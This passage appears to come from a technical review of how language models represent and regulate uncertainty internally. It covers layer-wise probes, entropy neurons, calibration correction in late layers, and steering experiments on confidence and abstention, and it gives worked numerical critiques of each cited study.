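In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues offer a more direct comparison with output entropy, because neither their score nor entropy learns from labelled answers. For each token in the answer, they measure the cosine similarity between every layer's hidden state and the last layer's, then find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. Their score is an equally weighted sum of two numbers, one that is high when similarity varies little before the bend and one that is high when it climbs steeply afterwards.

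The combined score has an average AUROC of 0.708 across six models and four question-answering datasets. This is 0.071 higher than output entropy (0.637) and 0.045 higher than output entropy adjusted for length (0.663).

This gain is puzzling because the two parts of the score average only 0.53 and 0.55 alone, barely better than guessing, although Bu and colleagues describe them as effective individually. For a simple sum to reach 0.71, most of the variation in one part would have to cancel variation in the other. If both parts are normally distributed with equal spread, their correlation would have to be about −0.93. That is possible, but without evidence of such a correlation it is hard to say what the score detects.

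### Best in the middle, and different for each subject

Probes for uncertainty show where in the network errors are easiest to predict. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's next answer would be right. They used 16 datasets of factual, scientific, mathematical and programming questions, and trained a separate probe for each dataset and layer.

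The probes work best between half and three quarters of the way through the network. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, average accuracy peaks at layer 17 and then gradually declines. In several Llama models, precision drops markedly in the last layers, so a larger share of the answers that a late probe flags as wrong are right. The peak comes a few layers earlier in instruction-tuned models, and model size makes little difference.

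A probe trained on one dataset often does little better than chance on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' weight vectors for different datasets are nearly at right angles. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models hold several distinct uncertainty directions rather than a single general one. Probes do transfer between related datasets, such as three sets of mathematical word problems.

Right angles between probes' weight vectors are weak evidence that the probes use separate signals. If two weight vectors share a component of length 1 and each also contains unrelated noise of length 3, their cosine similarity is only 0.1, even though both probes use the same signal. The poor transfer is stronger evidence, but it could partly come from the threshold. A probe can rank answers correctly on a new dataset and still classify nearly all of them as wrong, which lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Cohen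 and colleagues also treat 50% accuracy as guessing, which is too low a baseline when the model is usually wrong or usually right.

### How similar curves can still yield a useful score

A classifier can separate right and wrong answers well even if their average curves look alike. Suppose each layer provides one measurement that differs slightly between the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.63, which corresponds to the average correlation for prediction depth. If the measurements are normally distributed, their equally weighted sum has the following AUROC.

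| Measurements combined | Independent of each other | Correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Layers are strongly correlated because each one adds to the same residual stream, so summing over more of them soon stops helping. A trained classifier can use the correlation by subtracting one layer's value from another's. Suppose entropy varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1 at both layer 10 and layer 20, with a correlation of 0.98 between the layers. Wrong answers have the same average entropy as right ones at layer 10, but 0.2 more at layer 20. Layer 20 alone gives an AUROC of 0.56, and the average curves for right and wrong answers look almost identical. The difference between the layers has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it gives an AUROC of 0.76.

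The alignment of the curves in Kim and colleagues' result counts against detecting uncertainty from when an answer takes the lead. They conclude more broadly that it makes simple detection methods less feasible, but a linear probe is also a simple method, and it can pick up differences that the probability curves don't show. The size of the improvement is less certain, given the problems with the TriLens baselines and the two parts of Bu and colleagues' score.

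As with the conflict probes, the decline in late layers doesn't prove that the information is missing from the output. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern on logic puzzles: probes on Llama-2-7B told true from false conclusions better in the middle layers than in later ones. To show that information is lost, a study has to compare internal scores with output scores trained in the same way. The last layers can also change an answer's probability without changing which answer is most probable, and prediction depth doesn't measure such changes.

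These measures have not been tested on contradictory input. The questions Kim and colleagues used include ANLI, but "contradiction" is one of the possible answers there, as it is in the MNLI task Hossain and colleagues used. When the museum's leaflet contains both "open" and "closed", Yes and No might alternate in the lead through the middle layers, which would give a late prediction depth and low internal consistency. Or attention might give more weight to the opening line from the start, so that Yes leads early and stays ahead. Yes could end with a probability of 0.95 in both cases. A probe trained on wrong answers to trivia questions might miss the contradiction in either case, since such probes often fail even on wrong answers about another subject.

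## How the final layers set the model's confidence

The last layers can change an answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first. One way they do this is by lengthening the final hidden state, so that normalisation shrinks everything else in it. This is the reverse of the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair.

### Neurons that lower confidence but keep the answer

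A neuron is one entry in the wide inner vector of a feed-forward block. When active, it adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. A few have unusually long output vectors but hardly change any logit directly. This is odd because training penalises large weights, which should have shrunk a vector that had no use. Researchers had already found these neurons in GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained how they act.

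In GPT-2 Small, a hidden state has 768 numbers. Stolfo and colleagues split the model's unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a factor that measures how strongly the matrix responds to it. The last dozen or so factors are close to zero. The researchers call the space formed by the corresponding directions an effective null space, because a vector within it barely changes the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

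Suppose the final hidden state has a length of 10 and produces a logit difference of 4 between Yes and No, so Yes has a probability of 0.98. An entropy neuron then adds a component that the unembedding maps to zero, which raises the length to 15. Normalisation therefore shrinks the vector 1.5 times as much, so the logit difference falls to 4 × 10/15 = 2.67 and the probability of Yes falls to 0.935. Yes still ranks first because all logits shrink by the same factor. The effect resembles temperature scaling, except that the neuron's activation can vary with the input.

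The added component is at right angles to the rest of the vector, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem and a short component has almost no effect on the total length.

| Length of ignored component | Total length | Logit difference | p(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 10.05 | 3.98 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 3.58 | 0.973 |
| 11.2 | 15 | 2.67 | 0.935 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 1.79 | 0.857 |

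A conflict signal in the null space would therefore lower the model's confidence by itself, but only slightly unless it were about as long as the rest of the hidden state. A weaker signal could lower confidence as much only by activating a neuron with a long output vector.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over ordinary web text and measuring how much the model's loss changed. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token. They then repeated this with the normalisation scale held fixed, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small,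 LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. Training choices may explain part of this variation, since a small Pythia model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than the same model trained without it.

Lower confidence protects a model against large losses when it is wrong. In the example, if the correct answer is No, the entropy neuron cuts the loss from 4.02 to 2.73. If the correct answer is Yes, it raises the loss only from 0.02 to 0.07. The neuron therefore reduces the average loss whenever Yes is wrong more than about 3.7% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed the same trade-off in GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neuron. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong, such as when it continued "Mes" with "otherapy"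 in one web text.

### A signal from the middle layers that reaches the output

When a text repeats itself, a model can predict the next token by copying what came next the first time. Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token after it. Copying can make a model too confident. For example, after a text mentions "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." may be followed by a different name.

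Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. Entropy fell sharply in the second half. When the researchers kept the strongest entropy neuron from rising above its first-half average, entropy in the second half was up to 70% lower still, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%. Limiting two of the other entropy neurons raised entropy slightly.

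The researchers then traced the neuron's activation to three induction heads about halfway through the 12-layer network. They disabled each head by making it attend only to the first token. Disabling one head substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and disabling all three brought it close to its level on the first 100 tokens. They regard this as preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal of repetition.

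In this case, heads in the middle layers detect repetition in the text, and a neuron in the last layer makes the output less certain in response. A contradiction would need a similar path to lower the model's confidence. Detecting repetition is not enough to detect a contradiction, because a leaflet can contain repetition without any contradiction.

### Neurons that push towards common words

Last-layer neurons can also adjust confidence by changing the logits directly. When the context gives a model little information about the next token, each token's frequency in ordinary text is a reasonable default prediction. Stolfo and colleagues computed these frequencies from Pythia 410M's public training text and found that the model's output distribution tends to be closer to them when its entropy is high. They also identified token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in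 proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

Unlike pure rescaling, shifting the logits towards common tokens can change the answer. Suppose No is three times as common as Yes in the training text, and the neurons add half of each token's log-frequency to its logit. The margin then moves towards No by 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55, regardless of what is in the leaflet. This shift is therefore a poor way to express doubt about a yes-or-no question.

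One neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that this happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

### Entropy neurons when the prompt contradicts memory

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of entropy neurons on conflicting input in *Context Copying Modulation*. The model had to continue prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The researchers classified each answer as coming from the prompt (Italy), from stored knowledge (France) or from neither. They then replaced the activations of a few entropy neurons in the last layer (12 of 8,192 neurons in Phi-1.5) with their averages and counted how often the source of the answer changed. As a control, they did the same with 100 random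 sets of other neurons.

The first column of numbers gives the share of all prompts on which the source changed. Each of the other columns shows how often one kind of answer changed to the prompt's answer, with the average for random neurons after the slash.

| Model | Any change of source | Neither → prompt | Memory → prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
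| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% / 0.3% | 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 2.2% / 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.9% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The overall changes are small, but in every model they are larger than those from at least 91% of the random control sets of neurons. In four models, the evidence for suppressed copying comes mainly from answers classed as matching neither the model's memory nor the context. Changes from memory-based to context-based answers exceed the control only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B.

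The "neither" class includes some answers that probably come from memory, which makes the two columns harder to separate. For example, Llama-3-8B answered Burns when asked for the capital of Harney County after a prompt that put the county in Taiwan. Burns is the county seat, but the dataset lists the stored answer as Oregon, so the answer was classed as "neither".

A more serious limitation is that the experiment recorded only the models' answers. The models always produced the top-ranked token, and a neuron that only rescales the logits cannot change which token that is. Removing such a neuron could halve the entropy on every prompt without changing any answer. The changes in the table must therefore come almost entirely from effects other than pure rescaling, so they are weak evidence of how the neurons regulate confidence.

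The replacement values are also a problem, because the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the conflicting prompts. If a neuron responds to every contradiction with an activation of 3, its average is also 3, so the replacement changes nothing. The experiment can therefore detect differences in activation between conflicting prompts, but not a response they all share. The researchers also set the neurons to three standard deviations above their average, or to the highest value observed if that was lower. This changed the source of 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers, but a change that large more likely reflects disruption of the model than the neurons' normal role.

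The prompts also repeat themselves, which activates entropy neurons even without a contradiction. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of France. Paris is the capital of". Both repeat the same phrase, but only the first contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If entropy neurons respond to the contradiction, they should be more active on the first prompt, and removing them should lower the output entropy more on that prompt.

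### A late correction of overconfidence

Entropy neurons in the last layer may be only part of a longer process. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to measure accuracy and calibration after every layer. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. In all four models they tested, the expected calibration error rises and then falls in the last few layers, while accuracy changes little. None of their tests was about contradictory input.

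| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Layer 22 | Layers 25–26 | Layers 26–28 | Layers 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 15 | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | Layers 16–17 | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 24 | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

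Joshi and colleagues call the fall a confidence correction phase. They could not isolate this phase as clearly on grammar, sentiment and common-sense questions. Accuracy on those questions often kept improving in the late layers or stayed low throughout, so they could not separate better calibration from changes in accuracy.

The overconfidence at layer 28 appears in a logit-lens reading, not in the model's output, so part of the apparent correction could come from differences in how well the lens fits each layer.

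The correction phase also doesn't show that the model distinguishes questions that warrant less confidence from the rest. Suppose 90% of leaflets are consistent and a model answers 98% of questions about them correctly, while the other 10% contradict themselves and it answers 50% correctly. Overall accuracy is 93.2%. If the model's confidence at layer 28 is 0.98 on every question, the calibration error is 0.048. If later layers lower every confidence to 0.935, the error falls to 0.003, but confidence on contradictory leaflets is still too high by 0.435.

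A correction that suits one kind of text can fail on another. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake. They found the late correction in every model on all three datasets. They then tested the models on articles that a language model had rewritten, with fake news in the style of a reputable outlet and real news in the style of a tabloid. These articles had a misleading style but did not contradict themselves.

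On the original articles in one dataset, LUN, Llama-3-8B was right 86.9% of the time with a calibration error of 0.016. Across four rewritten versions, its accuracy averaged about 49% and its calibration error rose to 0.335. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at least 0.85 on the originals and at most 0.82 on the rewritten articles. Confidence therefore fell somewhat, although Singh and colleagues describe the models as remaining just as confident. The late layers did not lower confidence by nearly as much as the 38-point drop in accuracy may have called for.

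### One calibration direction or many dimensions

Joshi and colleagues also looked for the vector behind the correction in Phi-2. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the hidden state, scaled each change to a length of 1 and averaged them:

c = (c(29) + c(30) + c(31)) / 3

Adding a small multiple of the vector c to the residual stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from the humanities questions in MMLU also worked on MMLU's other subjects and on TruthfulQA. The same method did not give consistent improvements in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, although all three have a correction phase.

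This result doesn't yet show that c specifically controls confidence, because c contains whatever the last three layers add on average, including changes unrelated to calibration. Adding almost any vector can also lengthen the hidden state, which shrinks the logits and makes an overconfident model less confident. Comparing c with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on its direction.

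Joshi and colleagues report that c does not lie mainly in the null space of the unembedding, so it may work differently from entropy neurons. They also removed the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of the unembedding's factors and found only minor fluctuations in calibration error. They take this to mean that the null space plays a supporting role. But the test leaves the entropy neurons' main mechanism intact. Removing those factors eliminates only the neurons' direct effect on the logits, which was already close to zero. Their output still lengthens the hidden state, and normalisation still divides by that length.

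*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, February 2026) seems to contradict the idea of a single direction. It describes a probe trained to correct the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice answers. For each option, the probe predicts the gap between the ideal probability (1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and the probability the model assigned. At its standard strength, the method adjusts the predicted gaps to sum to zero, then adds them to the model's probabilities.

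Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the probe predicts gaps of −0.30, +0.25, +0.03 and +0.02. The corrected probabilities are 0.40, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.07, so the second option now ranks first. On MMLU questions held out from training, the method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and lowered its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.033. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 54.0% and calibration error fell from 0.221 to 0.062.

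Miao and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features behind these gains. They removed 300 features one at a time, and the average change in calibration error was only 0.000125. Steering with groups of the best features didn't help. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points and calibration error rose by 0.14 points. They conclude that information about correctness is spread across many dimensions.

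The two findings can both be true, because a single direction can have small components in every dimension. If a signal lies along a direction with equal components in all 4,096 entries of a hidden state, deleting one entry removes only 0.02% of the signal, and a probe that combines all the entries can still recover it. Miao and colleagues' CORAL results also give some support to a single direction, because probes with one to three hidden layers did slightly worse than a linear probe, which reads just one direction.

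The studies also measure different things. Joshi and colleagues' vector is meant to change the model's confidence in whichever answer it prefers, and it does not reduce accuracy. CORAL estimates which option is right and adjusts the output probabilities, so it can change the answer. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it leaves the hidden states unchanged. CORAL works best with hidden states from layers 17 to 21 of DeepSeek-7B-Chat, well before the late correction in Joshi and colleagues' models. Its success shows that the middle layers contain useful information about correctness, but it does not show that later layers use this information to set confidence. To compare the two signals, researchers would have to find both in the same model and test whether changing one affects the other.

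### What instruction tuning changes

Most of the evidence on entropy neurons comes from base models, which have learned only to predict the next token. Instruction tuning then teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Singh and colleagues found that the late correction can remain after this tuning. However, the tuning often makes a well-calibrated model less well calibrated.

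*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open-ended questions. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group those with the same meaning. If "Paris" makes up 40% of the samples, "It's Paris" 30% and "Rome" 30%, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if the most common meaning is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70, and likewise at other confidence levels.

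The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. The models answered in a single word, in a full sentence or after written reasoning. Only the base models were reliably calibrated, and only when they answered without reasoning first.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the loss that base models minimise. Suppose a model gives its preferred meaning a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. With two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

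To make the adjustment, the model has to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. This should be easy for a short factual answer. It is much harder when the answer depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet, which would explain why the model is no longer well calibrated when it writes out its reasoning.

Instruction tuning can remove the training incentive for calibration. Suppose answer A is right on 70% of a group of questions and B on the other 30%. Next-token training gives the lowest loss when the model assigns A a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, choosing A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest when the model is completely certain of A (q = 1). Instruction-tuning methods vary, and some limit this effect. The November 2025 version of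 the paper links poorer calibration to reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The abstract for ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, refers more generally to instruction-tuning procedures.

Even a well-calibrated base model may be overconfident when its input contradicts itself. The theory applies to a set of questions only if the model is already close to the lowest loss it can easily reach on that set. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible when similar material makes up a reasonable share of the training text, but contradictory leaflets followed by questions are probably rare in that text.

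When contradictory leaflets do occur in training, lowering confidence greatly reduces the loss. If two equally reliable statements conflict and the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, its average loss is 1.52, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. But the model can lower its confidence for contradictory leaflets alone only if its hidden states distinguish them from consistent ones in a form that the components controlling confidence can use.

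### Connecting the conflict signal to confidence

To look for that connection, researchers could first compare the activations of entropy neurons on matched contradictory and consistent leaflets. They could then remove the conflict signal in the middle layers, as Stolfo and colleagues disabled the induction heads in their work on repetition, and check whether this lowers those activations and the norm of the final hidden state. They should also measure output entropy, because confidence may depend on other components in the last few layers.

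A model can therefore lower its confidence in its final layers, even after its answer has settled. This helps with contradictions only if the conflict signal reaches the components that regulate confidence and causes them to lower it.

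## Steering experiments: do internal uncertainty signals change the output?

A model can hold a signal of its own uncertainty without using it to set its output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found two uncertainty signals in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One tracks the entropy of the model's next prediction, and the other tracks how unexpected the latest token was. Steering along the entropy signal barely changed the output entropy, while steering along the unexpectedness signal changed it by about the intended amount.

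The study is about how instruction-tuned models respond to their own writing, and none of its tests use contradictory documents. When Llama processed its own chat replies, the median entropy of its predictions was 0.02 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), compared with 1.74 on web pages. Much of this gap may come from the difference between chat replies and web pages. But when Llama and four other instruction-tuned models each processed all five models' answers to the same 20 questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

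### Entropy and surprise

G. and Lindsey recorded the hidden state at each token together with several numbers, including the entropy of the model's prediction from that hidden state and the surprise of the token it had just read. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model had given that token. It is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01.

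The researchers sorted the hidden states into bins by entropy and averaged the states in each bin, then did the same for surprise. In both cases the averages lie in order along a curve, so the hidden state indicates roughly how high the entropy or the surprise is. To steer towards a bin, they subtracted the overall average from the bin's average and added a multiple of the result to the hidden states.

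Steering from the lowest entropy bin to the highest moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. The bins span 0.93 nats, so the output entropy should have risen by about that much if the model used this signal to set its output. Steering towards the surprise bins over a comparable range moved the output entropy by roughly the size of those bins.

A probe could read both the surprise and entropy signals from the hidden state, but only the surprise signal changes the output when steered. The entropy signal tracks the model's uncertainty, but steering it doesn't change that uncertainty.

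An experiment with ordinary text supports the result for surprise. The researchers fixed a context, appended one of 20 possible next tokens, from the most probable to much less probable ones, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. With H for the entropy before the token, H′ for the entropy after it and S for the token's surprise, the results approximately fit a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

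If the model samples a token from its own distribution, the token's surprise equals H on average, so S − H measures how much more surprising the token is than expected. The slope a was similar in chats and web text. The constant β was strongly negative only in chats, where entropy tends to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Appending a different token also changes what the text is about, which steering avoids.

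The two steering tests differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The entropy test steered layers 4 to 20 with 1.5 times the difference between averages, while the surprise test steered layers 0 to 39 with half the difference. The multiples are unlikely to explain the contrast in results, since the entropy test used the larger one, but the choice of layers might. The 59 layers after layer 20 can recompute the entropy from the rest of the hidden state, and an added vector can fade as it passes through later layers, as Hahami and colleagues found.

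The entropy test also used only a direction taken from the model's own chat replies. When Llama read another model's replies in the same chat format, its entropy and surprise directions were almost at right angles to those for its own text. A pasted leaflet is someone else's text too, so the entropy direction for it might behave differently. The result shows that one entropy direction has little effect in the first quarter of the network, but the model could still use an internal estimate of its entropy.

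A contradiction could plausibly lower a model's confidence through surprise. If a leaflet says "Open every day", the word "Closed" in its small print is probably less expected than it would be without that line. But an unusual word in a consistent leaflet is surprising too, and a model trained on many leaflets with exceptions in small print may expect an exception. The surprise signal also tracks the latest token, which is at the end of the prompt rather than in the small print by the time the model answers.

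### Reporting a mismatch without using surprise

G. and Lindsey also created a conflict between what the model was about to write and what its reply already contained. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then started its reply with "Haggis is". For all eight subjects they tried, the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The abstract and the figure both show this result, though one sentence in the paper gives the opposite. The base model showed the reverse pattern, so the vaguer request alone doesn't explain the rise.

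They then told the model that someone might have written the start of its answer and asked whether this had happened. In the five subjects where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced attention's stored keys and values for the user's request with those from the request to describe haggis. This removed the mismatch between request and reply, and the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

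To find out which directions produce this effect, they split the resulting change in each layer's attention output into two parts. The part along the entropy and surprise directions left the verdict unchanged, while the part at right angles to them reproduced the full effect.

In this model, reporting a mismatch therefore doesn't depend on the directions that track entropy and surprise. If the same is true of contradictions in a document, a model could warn the reader about a contradiction without becoming less certain of its answer, or become less certain without warning the reader.

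### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A model can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 hard factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They told the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions.

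The researchers built the steering vector from 50 other questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In half of them, the probability of Gemma's best answer was far above that of abstaining, and in the other half the two probabilities were close. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the hidden state's length, multiplied it by between 0.5 and 2, and added or subtracted it at a single layer. The effect peaked at layer 31. The table gives averages over layers 30 to 40, and its two middle rows can be derived from the other two.

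| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Between the two extremes, Gemma answered another 59.5% of the questions and got about half of these right. The questions it had declined were therefore only slightly harder for it than those it still answered. Steering had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer.

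Steering towards high confidence also raised the probability of the best real answer and lowered that of abstaining, so it did affect the output distribution. But this can happen without the best answer becoming any more likely relative to the other three. In the example below, 0.37 and 0.25 are Gemma's average probabilities without steering for its best answer and for abstaining, and the other numbers are made up.

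| | Best answer | Second | Third | Fourth | Abstain | Best answer's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 49% |
| After | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 49% |

Taking 0.20 away from the abstention option raises the probability of every other answer by the same proportion. A conflict signal that only moved probability to and from this option would therefore help a system that lets the model abstain, but not a user who asks for Yes or No, because the ratio between those two probabilities would stay the same.

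The vector's design makes this a real possibility. The two groups of questions used to build it differ in the probability of the best answer (0.64 and 0.29) and also in the probability of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27), so the vector may partly encode a preference for abstaining (option 5). Kumaran and colleagues built it this way to capture confidence in the setting where the model uses it. Adding the same vector to a version of the questions without option 5 would show whether it also spreads probability over the four answers.

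In their statistical analysis, the shift of probability between abstaining and answering accounts for 67% of steering's effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounts for 26%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma always gave its most probable option and so abstained whenever that was option 5. The probability shift is therefore calculated from the same probabilities that determine the choice it is supposed to explain.

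A result from GPT-4o avoids this problem, although it involves no steering. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence on questions without an abstention option, then asked the same questions with one. When the earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, the model was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. Abstention was therefore correlated with confidence among real answers, but the result does not show that confidence caused the change.

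The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, 13 of which got Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

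### When the prompt decides whether steering works

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found that the same steering vector can make a model abstain often under one prompt and almost never under another. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. One problem in each pair is answerable. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable event ends, or the question itself has no answer.

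The steering vector is the average hidden state on unanswerable problems minus the average on answerable ones, scaled to a length of 1. A vector computed from one kind of problem was applied to another kind, at a single layer and at every token, with a strength of up to 10. The standard prompt didn't mention abstaining, and the guiding prompt added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. A panel of three language models judged whether each reply was an abstention.

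The table shows how the share of abstentions changed at the highest strength, with steering vectors from the standard prompt. The researchers steered towards abstention on answerable problems and away from it on unanswerable ones.

| Model | Answerable, standard prompt | Answerable, guiding prompt | Unanswerable, standard prompt | Unanswerable, guiding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% | 10% → 4% | 67% → 32% |
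| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% | 47% → 40% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% | 41% → 35% | 52% → 34% |

Pramono and colleagues conclude that in Qwen, the prompt controls whether the signal affects the output. They argue that the signal exists under both prompts, because vectors from the standard prompt work almost as well under the guiding prompt as vectors from the guiding prompt itself (54% and 60% abstention). The standard prompt prevents the signal from leading the model to answer "I don't know". It seems to block the signal's effect in that direction only, since steering could still reduce abstention on unanswerable problems.

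They describe the gate as full in Qwen, partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA. Even the partial gate in Gemma is doubtful, because they infer it from final abstention rates, which are higher under the guiding prompt but were also higher there before steering. Steering with vectors from the standard prompt added 14 percentage points under both prompts. Only vectors from the guiding prompt had a larger effect under the guiding prompt (32 points, compared with 17 under the standard prompt).

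A gate isn't necessary to explain Qwen's results on answerable problems either. Suppose a model abstains whenever an internal score is above zero, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and steering adds 1.3 to each score. If the average score is −1.2 under the guiding prompt, steering raises abstention from 11.5% to 54%. If the average is −3.7 under the standard prompt, steering raises abstention from 0.01% to 0.8%. This model has no gate, but under the standard prompt its scores are usually so far below zero that steering rarely changes its replies.

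Pramono and colleagues counted only replies, but measuring the probability of an abstaining reply could distinguish the two explanations. If there is a gate, steering should hardly change this probability under the standard prompt. If there is a distant threshold, steering should multiply a tiny probability many times, even though the written answer stays the same.

Vectors also differed in how well they carried over to other kinds of problem. Under the guiding prompt, vectors from problems with hidden outcomes made Qwen abstain on 75% of answerable problems of other kinds, compared with 15% for vectors from problems with unpredictable events. Both worked on their own kind of problem. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a wall hiding the outcome makes it obvious that evidence is missing, whereas a video that stops early still looks complete.

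*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) reported a similar effect for text, where adding or removing a direction for unanswerable questions changed how often two open-weight models abstained. It mainly concerns passages that lack the information needed for an answer. Even two kinds of missing visual evidence can have different directions in Qwen, so a direction for missing information may not detect the problem in a leaflet that gives two incompatible answers.

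### Separate directions for kinds of uncertainty

The U-Space method of Braun and colleagues has four directions, including one for conflicting evidence. The researchers build them without example questions, using published lists of words that express doubt or certainty. A separate language model sorts the words into four categories.

| Category | Examples of doubt words | Examples of certainty words |
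|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, confusing | doubtless, unchanging |
| Incompleteness | unknown, undetermined, unexplained | complete, undisputed |
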